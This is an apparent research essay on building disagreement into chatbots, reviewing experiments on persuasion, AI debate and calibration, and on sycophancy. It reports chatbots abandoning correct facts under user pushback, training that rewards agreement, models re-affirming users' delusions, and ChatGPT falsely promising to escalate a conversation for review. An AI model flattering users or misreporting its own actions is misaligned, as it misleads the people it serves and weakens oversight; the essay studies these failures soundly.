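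A more likely explanation is how much people cared about the subject. Many students changed their answers on whether growth helps the environment, which is part of few students' identity. Opinions on gun control and abortion, which are familiar issues closely tied to party, moved by a couple of points. Kim's participants each discussed an issue they had picked as important, and their views did not move detectably. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also used different models and measured different things. But there were hints of the same pattern in the conspiracy experiments, where beliefs that people considered important weakened less.

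The choice of measure could explain much of the remaining difference between the results. If ten people each rated their support for a policy at 55 out of 100, and all dropped to 45 after a chatbot disagreed, Song and colleagues would probably have recorded ten changes of opinion. A study of attitude extremity would show no change, since everyone started and finished five points from the middle. If the ten people instead went from 95 to 75, extremity would fall by 20 points, but nobody would change sides. The headline figures of 59% and 2.28 points are therefore on different scales, so they don't show that one effect was larger than the other.

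The use of facts probably explains another part of the differences. Of these studies, only Rathje's third experiment compared opposition with and without facts, and it found that agreeing and disagreeing chatbots had different effects only when they used facts. Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's party and stance but not its evidence, so their chatbot may have been better at stating a position than at supporting it. That would explain why people learned something about their party but didn't change their minds about the issue.

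One experiment could test several of these explanations by having people discuss one issue they care about and one they don't with a chatbot that opposes them, with or without evidence, while a control group talks about pets. Researchers would need to measure positions and certainty on a continuous scale, and again a month later. Of the six studies of opinion in the table, only Kim's reports a follow-up of that kind, and by then there was no change in positions to trace. The conspiracy dialogues from 2024 still had an effect after two months, so a chatbot can produce lasting change when it has strong evidence against a false belief, but no one has yet shown that a two-point shift on gun control lasts.

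## Whether built-in disagreement makes beliefs more accurate

Experiments on gun control or defence spending can measure whether people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. Researchers can check this on questions with a known answer, and on those questions moderation is a poor goal. A woman who is 90% sure of something true becomes less accurate if a chatbot talks her down to 75%. A chatbot that pulls everyone towards the middle makes people who are wrong more accurate and people who are right less accurate, so its overall effect depends on how many of each it talks to.

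### Ten users and a 15-point shift

Suppose ten people each ask a chatbot about a different claim, and each is 80% sure that the claim is true. Six of the claims are true and four are false. A person's error is the distance between her answer and the truth, which is 100 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Six people are therefore off by 20 points and four by 80, and the average error is

(6 × 20 + 4 × 80) / 10 = 44 points.

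A chatbot that always opposes the user moves all ten of them 15 points towards the middle, to 65%. The average error is now

(6 × 35 + 4 × 65) / 10 = 47 points.

Everyone has become more moderate, but the group is three points further from the truth. Constant opposition would lower the average error only if more than half of the users were wrong. Most participants in the conspiracy experiments were wrong, but people who are right also use chatbots made for the general public.

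A chatbot that disagrees only when the evidence contradicts the user would not change the beliefs of the six people who were right. It would move the other four to 65%, which cuts the average error to 38. The error would still fall, to about 42, if the chatbot misjudged a quarter of the correct claims and a quarter of the incorrect ones. It would then oppose three of the four people who were wrong and, on average, one and a half of the six who were right.

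| Invented figures | Six who are right | Four who are wrong | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 80% | 80% | 44 | 0.28 |
| Chatbot that always opposes | 65% | 65% | 47 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot that follows the evidence | 80% | 65% | 38 | 0.19 |

Constant opposition looks different in the last column. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. People who are 80% sure but right only 60% of the time are overconfident. At 65% they are close to calibrated, so their score improves, but the same six of the ten are on the right side as before. Constant opposition can reduce a group's overconfidence without helping anyone in it find out whether she is wrong.

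A chatbot that follows the evidence also agrees when the user is right. If it gave those six users good reasons for their belief and their confidence rose to 95%, the average error would fall to 29. A study that measured only attitude extremity would record this as hardening in all six.

### An adviser that always disagrees

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested something close to constant opposition. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the participant's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

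In the first experiment, with 123 students, the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. The AI persuaded them 79% of the time. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. Disagreement replaced these students' tentative answers with confident ones that were no more likely to be right.

In the third experiment, the AI talked 42% of participants out of the correct answer they had been most confident in. In the fourth, people were about 90% sure of their answers to the fifth question, but half of them were wrong. This time, accuracy rose from 50% to 61%. That figure includes people who talked to human advisers, who were much less convincing when they argued for something false. The AI persuaded 78% of the people who had been wrong and 63% of those who had been right, which would put accuracy among its users at about 58%.

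The participants' confidence seems to explain much of the difference between the first and fourth experiments. Jones and colleagues pooled all four and estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had almost no advantage with people who were 50% confident, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points with those who were 90% confident. Someone who is confidently right may know enough to spot a bad argument. This is a problem for designers because people tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and on those subjects disagreement easily moves them either toward the truth or away from it.

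People also didn't learn to discount a bad adviser unless they were told the right answers. In the second experiment, participants weren't told, and they followed an AI 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations and 90% of the time if it had always been right. In the first experiment, where they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%. People with everyday questions about health or politics are rarely shown the correct answer afterward.

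Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct", so users of a clearly labelled devil's advocate mode might be warier than they were. The participants also had no stake in puzzles about physics and earned nothing extra for being right.

### Two debaters compared with one adviser

A chatbot can also present the cases for and against the user's view side by side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared this arrangement with a single adviser. They chose 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones.

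Each judge called a claim true or false, rated their confidence, went through three rounds of discussion, and answered again. In the debate version, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question either. In the other version, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was correct about half the time. All of the AIs had reference sources to cite. Each version had 448 sessions.

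| Version | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One adviser who took the judge's side | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| One adviser who opposed the judge | 62.8% | 58.7% |

The bottom row shows the pattern from the ten-user example in real people. About 75% of judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer when the opposing adviser was right. About half of those who started out right switched to the incorrect answer when the adviser opposed them. Opposition lowered accuracy overall because more judges had started out right than wrong.

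Judges kept correct answers more often when they heard two debaters instead of a single adviser. Those with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Calibration was also better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better). Rating every answer at 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after a debate, though they were still overconfident, and worse after hearing one adviser.

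Rahman and colleagues report that, compared with a single adviser, debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. Judges in both groups became about seven points more accurate after debate than they had been before it. The gap was larger among mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

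Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, debate mainly protected true beliefs and was no better than the single adviser at correcting false ones. Of those who were initially right, 13.1% switched to a wrong answer after debate, compared with 26.7% after hearing from the single adviser. Of those who were initially wrong, debate corrected 33.3% and the single adviser 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start, which suggests that many of the claims were too technical to judge from a general view of the pandemic.

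A follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on less heated subjects. In it, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides of the debate. Each person saw only one discussion, so nothing could carry over from earlier ones. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser.

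The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. With two options, a group that starts at 41% would rise to about 50% if everyone guessed again. The gap between the two groups at the end, about nine points, is a fairer estimate and is close to the ten points in the COVID-19 experiment. But each group had fewer than 100 people, so the gap could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had some participants discuss the claim together after reading the debate, and this did not make them more accurate.

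Debate may help only when the debaters know more than the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate worked better than a single adviser in an earlier experiment where the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, AI judges have not consistently done better with debate than by answering the question themselves.

### When the model is usually right

Outperforming a single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak test of built-in disagreement, because ordinary chatbots do better than that on most factual questions and a user could simply believe them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments for both answers still help when the model is usually right. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants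 knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer was correct on three questions out of four.

All participants guessed first, then questioned the chatbot freely and answered again. Half also read an argument from the model for each answer before the conversation. Those who read the arguments ended at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, but their improvement was not significantly larger. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time.

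Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate than the other group on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated. They found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. But people who had read both arguments were worse calibrated, by 0.046 on the Brier score, probably because they doubted a model that was right three times out of four.

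People who oversee AI systems increasingly have to check answers on subjects where the system outperforms them, and they often know which answer it chose. If knowing this makes them defer to the system, they will approve its mistakes. A method that helps mainly when the system is wrong may therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve average accuracy.

Having people check the answer themselves did not work as a substitute. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The lists made no significant difference to accuracy (73% with them, 74% without). Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. After their research, freelancers both with and without lists were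 more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have counted every detail that checked out as support for the conclusion.

These results are consistent with the debate experiments if the value of an opposing argument depends on what the user would otherwise have believed. Hearing the other side improves accuracy by about ten points when the adviser is right half of the time, but by little on average when it is right three quarters of the time. The remaining benefit comes mostly from cases where the model is wrong.

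### Accuracy without the chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people over four weeks to test whether being corrected by a chatbot makes people better at judging later claims on their own. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items without help.

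This chatbot was close to the design that disagrees only when the evidence contradicts the user. It searched the web, argued with participants who were wrong and backed those who were right. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations where they had started out wrong and kept it in 99% of those where they had been right. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. The researchers had removed the six items, out of 55, that the chatbot got wrong, so this gain is roughly the best such a design could achieve.

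None of this carried over to judgments people made without help. When they judged new items alone straight after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this drop could be due to chance.

The firmer conclusion from this decline is that a month of being corrected did not make participants detectably better at spotting fakes. The decline doesn't prove that the chatbot eroded anyone's skill, because no group did the same task without AI, and people may have grown tired or bored by the third session.

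Rani and colleagues also examined whether 21 conversational habits were associated with better or worse judgement. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better afterwards. When it played devil's advocate, they did worse during the conversation, with a strong correlation of −0.56. But that correlation rests on only six cases, and devil's advocacy was just one of the 21 habits examined. The chatbot may also have played devil's advocate because a conversation was already going badly. The finding is a reason to run an experiment, but it is too weak by itself to count against devil's advocacy.

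### False balance

A chatbot that presents both sides can mislead people even if every sentence is accurate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one, and traces it to journalists' honest wish to be fair. Suppose 19 of 20 good studies find that a supplement does nothing for memory. A chatbot that always gives three paragraphs to each side would make the evidence look evenly split. A user who had been 95% sure that the supplement was useless might reasonably treat that split as new evidence and become only 70% sure.

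*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists false balance among the reasons people gave for disliking AI answers to political questions.

Yet the debate experiments gave true and false claims equal time, and accuracy went up. The debaters could answer each other and the judge could question them, which two columns of text don't allow. The starting point also mattered. Among mainstream judges, 64% had been right at first. Debate turned about 13% of the correct answers into wrong ones and about 43% of the wrong answers into correct ones, so there were enough errors for the corrections to win. If the same rates held on a question that 95 people in 100 already get right, debate would mislead about 13 of them and correct two, and accuracy would fall to roughly 84%. The break-even point is about 76%. (The rates would surely differ for well-known facts, which people are harder to talk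 out of, but the direction of the problem would not.)

The usual reply is that a chatbot can weight perspectives by the evidence behind them. It could tell the user that one study in 20 found an effect, explain what that study did and say why most researchers doubt it. The user would still hear the opposing case and learn how much weight to give it. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes an instruction of this kind for a model that answers from a set of documents. The model must not accept a conclusion because a document is longer or more strongly worded. It must compare the strongest evidence on each side and report a disagreement if the question is genuinely contested.

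Instructions to argue both sides of everything may be a bigger cause of false balance than the models' own tendencies. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports how three language models reacted when users voiced scepticism about science. None started treating settled findings as open, and one, Llama, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly.

Weighting makes the user depend on the chatbot's judgement of the evidence. If the weights shift with her opinion, the chatbot is still being sycophantic, but in a way that is harder to notice. She probably wouldn't catch the error herself, judging by the students who followed a persistently wrong adviser. If the chatbot gave its grounds for each weight, such as the number and size of the studies, she could at least check part of that judgement. Such weights apply only to questions of fact. Where people differ over values,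 as Ana and her neighbour do about the meadow, giving both sides equal space isn't false balance.

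## Whether chatbots would keep disagreeing and people would keep using them

A chatbot can correct Ana's view of the bypass only if it stands by its assessment when she objects and she doesn't switch to one that agrees with her. Neither is certain, because developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, which favours agreement, and participants in Rathje's experiments consistently picked sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

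### How training rewards agreement

After a language model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to act as an assistant. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a common method, in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second system that scores answers, then trains the model to give answers that score highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the scoring system learns to reward agreement.

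In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied data from such comparisons and found that raters were more likely to favour replies that matched the user's stated views. Both the raters and the scoring systems sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one.

Even a slight preference can produce a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer in 55 out of 100 comparisons between answers that are otherwise equally good. In a standard simplified model of this kind of training,

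odds of agreeing after = odds of agreeing before × (55/45)^(1/β),

where β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, its odds of agreeing go from 1 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1. It now agrees 88% of the time, although the raters were almost indifferent.

Developers also reward other qualities, such as accuracy, so the outcome depends on the balance. OpenAI lost that balance in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It completed the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after finding that ChatGPT had become noticeably more sycophantic. The company believed that several changes had together weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledged can favour agreeable responses. Withdrawing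 the update did not solve the problem, since Allan Brooks had his conversations about pi in May.

Built-in disagreement would face the same pressure. Users would probably give more thumbs-down ratings to a chatbot that objects to their opinions, and if those ratings count in training, the next version will object less. A developer could avoid this by leaving out ratings from conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to disagree.

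OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a rule against sycophancy. The company asks that factual answers not change just to agree with the user, and that feedback on subjective questions be thoughtful and constructive. The rule doesn't require a chatbot to play devil's advocate. A chatbot that followed it would disagree with mistaken users and agree with those who were right, like the chatbot that follows the evidence in the ten-user example.

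### What happens when users push back

Available tests suggest that many models have not followed such a rule reliably. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University found that users who push back often enough can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. Tianyu Jiang, who worked on the project, said the models refuse at first but give in after a few more turns. In a preprint from Texas A&M, another AI played a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and the chatbots had yielded in more of the conversations by the later checkpoints. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since its study.

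UNESCO and University College London published a larger test in November 2026. Models answered about 90% of climate questions correctly in English, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by pretending to be an expert, and finally by arguing from made-up evidence. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that about eight in ten concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

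Most of the models' concessions therefore came before the user had offered any evidence, real or invented. By contrast, people in the conspiracy experiments hardly changed their beliefs when a chatbot disagreed without giving facts. If Ana and a chatbot disagree about the bypass and neither brings up anything new, the chatbot may be more likely than she is to give in.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that when users challenge an answer without giving a reason, models abandon correct answers but do not fix wrong ones. So backing down in this way isn't open-mindedness, and a user can't make a chatbot more accurate just by asking whether it is sure.

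The UNESCO test gives little guidance about any particular chatbot. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) points out that the published report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth therefore ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by stating that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped stating this in five of its nine conversations, four times when Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

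Going quiet in this way is easy to miss. *SPINE* (2026), a test of models under sustained pressure, distinguishes it from openly giving in. It scores each reply on whether the model asserts the falsehood, how firmly it holds the correct position on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether it still states the correct fact. A chatbot can fail on the last point without saying anything untrue, but its built-in disagreement has still failed because the user no longer hears the other side.

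Newer models seem better at sticking to simple facts when users object. In November 2026 Mikah Sargent, who presents a show for TWiT, told GPT-6 that the capital of Australia was Sydney and that 51 was a prime number. It kept to the right answer through three increasingly frustrated objections on each. Sargent also described a quarrel in which Alex had cancelled on Jordan an hour before a birthday dinner. GPT-6 blamed Alex whether Sargent wrote as Alex or as Jordan. But after two objections that added no facts about the dinner, it softened its verdict, finding against Alex "only slightly".

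One person testing a few questions can't show how often a model gives way, but the contrast between facts and judgements is plausible. *Not One Belief* notes that early research found more sycophancy in larger models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), however, tested 17 models and found that larger models and models trained to reason were better at resisting undesirable views. Reasoning helps most when there is an answer to work out. No calculation can settle who was at fault over a birthday dinner, so the chatbot has less to support its answer when the user objects.

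### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot may become more agreeable just from knowing something about a user, even if the user never pushes back. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

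Each model answered without any background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile of the student distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
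| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect on agreeableness than the conversation it came from, though Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* presents agreeableness as an effect of long conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, given with the profile, may matter more than what the user has said. If so, developers could reduce agreeableness without making people keep their conversations short.

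The researchers also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations reflected a student's politics more closely only when the model could infer those politics, and the increase was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is a problem for built-in disagreement, because a chatbot needs Ana's reasons in order to answer them well, but having more information about her may make it more likely to take her side.

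GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, was the only one that did not become significantly more agreeable when given either kind of background from the students. Without background, it still failed to suggest any fault in 41% of its replies.

### Telling a chatbot not to agree

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives a mild example, to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and a firmer one that includes the line "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

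Instructions like these can work well on single questions. In *The Silicon Mirror* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers to 9.6% of 437 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An instruction to be truthful cut this to 2.1%. A more elaborate system that adjusts the model's behaviour as it goes cut it to 1.4%, a difference of only about three questions. The same system reduced a Gemini model's rate from 46.0% to 14.2%, so how much sycophancy remains depends heavily on the model.

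Instructing a chatbot not to be sycophantic can make some of its correct answers uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested the Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek models on questions in which the user had stated a false belief. The instruction reduced the rate at which the user's belief turned correct answers into wrong ones by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, about a fifth of the answers that had been correct despite the user's false belief became uncertain with the instruction added. An uncertain answer gives the user less to learn from than a correct one, although the problem was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

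Conversations are a harder test because an instruction has to keep working after the user replies. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had simulated users with delusional beliefs talk to Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Telling a model to be honest a few turns into the conversation produced clear objections. But after the simulated user returned to the original theme, the model affirmed the delusion again within a few more turns, even though it criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them on their own.

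Luthra's samples were small and most of the interventions used a single model, but the pattern matches what happened to Brooks, whose theory Gemini dismissed when he described it neutrally in a new chat. Luthra suspects, but has not tested, that a model's earlier approval influences what it writes next, so that one correction can't outweigh many friendly turns. If so, that is another reason for a chatbot to form its objections outside the conversation, and to do so at intervals rather than just once. An instruction at the start would also have an advantage over one given after the chatbot has agreed ten times.

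### What users prefer

Even a chatbot that reliably disagreed would need people willing to use it. Rathje's participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as biased. According to TWiT, participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated affirming and critical chatbots as similarly objective but trusted the affirming one more. People who think their chatbot is already objective have little reason to look for a setting that makes it argue.

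Some people do want to hear objections, and they can get them without a special mode. TWiT recommends asking for an assessment before giving one's own verdict, asking for the case against oneself, and telling the story as if it were about two other people. A ChatGPT user could also ask for criticism in her custom instructions, which apply to each new conversation. These habits take little effort, but they help only people who already suspect they might be wrong. Telling the story about other people may also fail if the chatbot's memory shows whose story it is.

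A friendly chatbot that presents unwelcome facts might keep more users, since Rathje's third experiment linked enjoyment to validation. But it is unclear how long people would put up with even a friendly one at home, where they don't have a paid participant's reason to finish the conversation.

### Who each design would reach

How much a feature changes beliefs overall depends on how many people use it as well as on how well it works:

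average change across all users = share who use it × average change among them.

If a devil's advocate mode lowers certainty by 10 points and 5% of users switch it on, average certainty across all users falls by half a point (0.05 × 10). Disagreement that is on by default reaches more users, even if many turn it off, and fewer might turn off a milder version.

| Design (invented figures) | Share of people who use it | Fall in certainty among them | Average fall across all users |
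|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition on request | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Opposition by default, removable | 30% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Balanced replies by default, removable | 70% | 5 points | 3.5 points |

In this example, the balanced version has the largest total effect, even though it affects each person half as much. The assumed 10-point effect is also high. Rathje and colleagues found a 2.28-point fall in extremity, which at 5% use would average about a tenth of a point.

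The average also doesn't show who the users are. A mode that people have to request would mostly attract those who have doubts or enjoy an argument, and people who are certain would leave it off. It could still help some people. Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, so he might well have pressed a button marked "challenge this". The button would have helped him only if it had sent his theory for a fresh assessment, because asking within the conversation brought more reassurance.

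A chatbot that always disagreed would challenge users who are certain, at least at first. It would also challenge users who are right, and constant opposition makes them less accurate. The most annoyed users could switch to another company's chatbot or object until this one stopped disagreeing. If it gave way at the first objection, users could turn the disagreement off even if its designers didn't intend that.

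Opposing and balanced replies involve a similar trade-off. The opposing chatbot that Song and colleagues tested changed more answers than the balanced one, but students trusted it less. Outside a laboratory, the opposing chatbot would probably lose its most confident users first. Those users might stay with a balanced chatbot but read only the half they liked. Balanced replies would then mainly reach people who have not made up their minds, and whose beliefs have had less time to harden.

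A chatbot could instead disagree only when a conversation shows signs of escalation, such as claims that grow bolder while the chatbot keeps praising them. The Penn State researchers and their colleagues at MIT suggest that developers could build models that detect when they are agreeing too much and flag those replies. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) provides some evidence that detection is possible, reporting that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But the chatbot itself can't be trusted to flag these conversations. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review.

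We can't tell from one severe case how often such a detector would be wrong. Suppose 10 conversations in 1,000 are hardening a false belief, and a detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 7 of the 10 and about 50 of the other 990. Only about one interruption in eight would be warranted, and people interrupted needlessly might start to ignore it. A gentle response, such as a neutral second assessment, would make false alarms less annoying. The detector would also miss beliefs that harden without obvious signs. For example, Ana could become a little surer about the bypass every week without her messages appearing to escalate.

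The designer has to decide whether users can turn the disagreement off. Those with the strongest views are probably the most likely to do so. But if the disagreement can't be turned off, more users may leave, and adults have a fair claim to decide how a tool talks to them. One compromise would be to let users turn it off only for one conversation at a time. The designer would then also have to keep the chatbot's memory from undoing this limit, because a stored profile noting that a user dislikes being contradicted could make later replies more agreeable even if the user never changed a setting.

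Reducing sycophancy in the ordinary chatbot avoids much of this problem, because users don't have to choose it. It would also directly reduce the agreement that raised people's confidence in the Michigan study. If it kept everyone's certainty from rising by 2 points, its average effect would be four times that of the devil's advocate mode that 5% of people switch on. Some users would notice and go elsewhere, but probably fewer than would leave a chatbot that argued with them.
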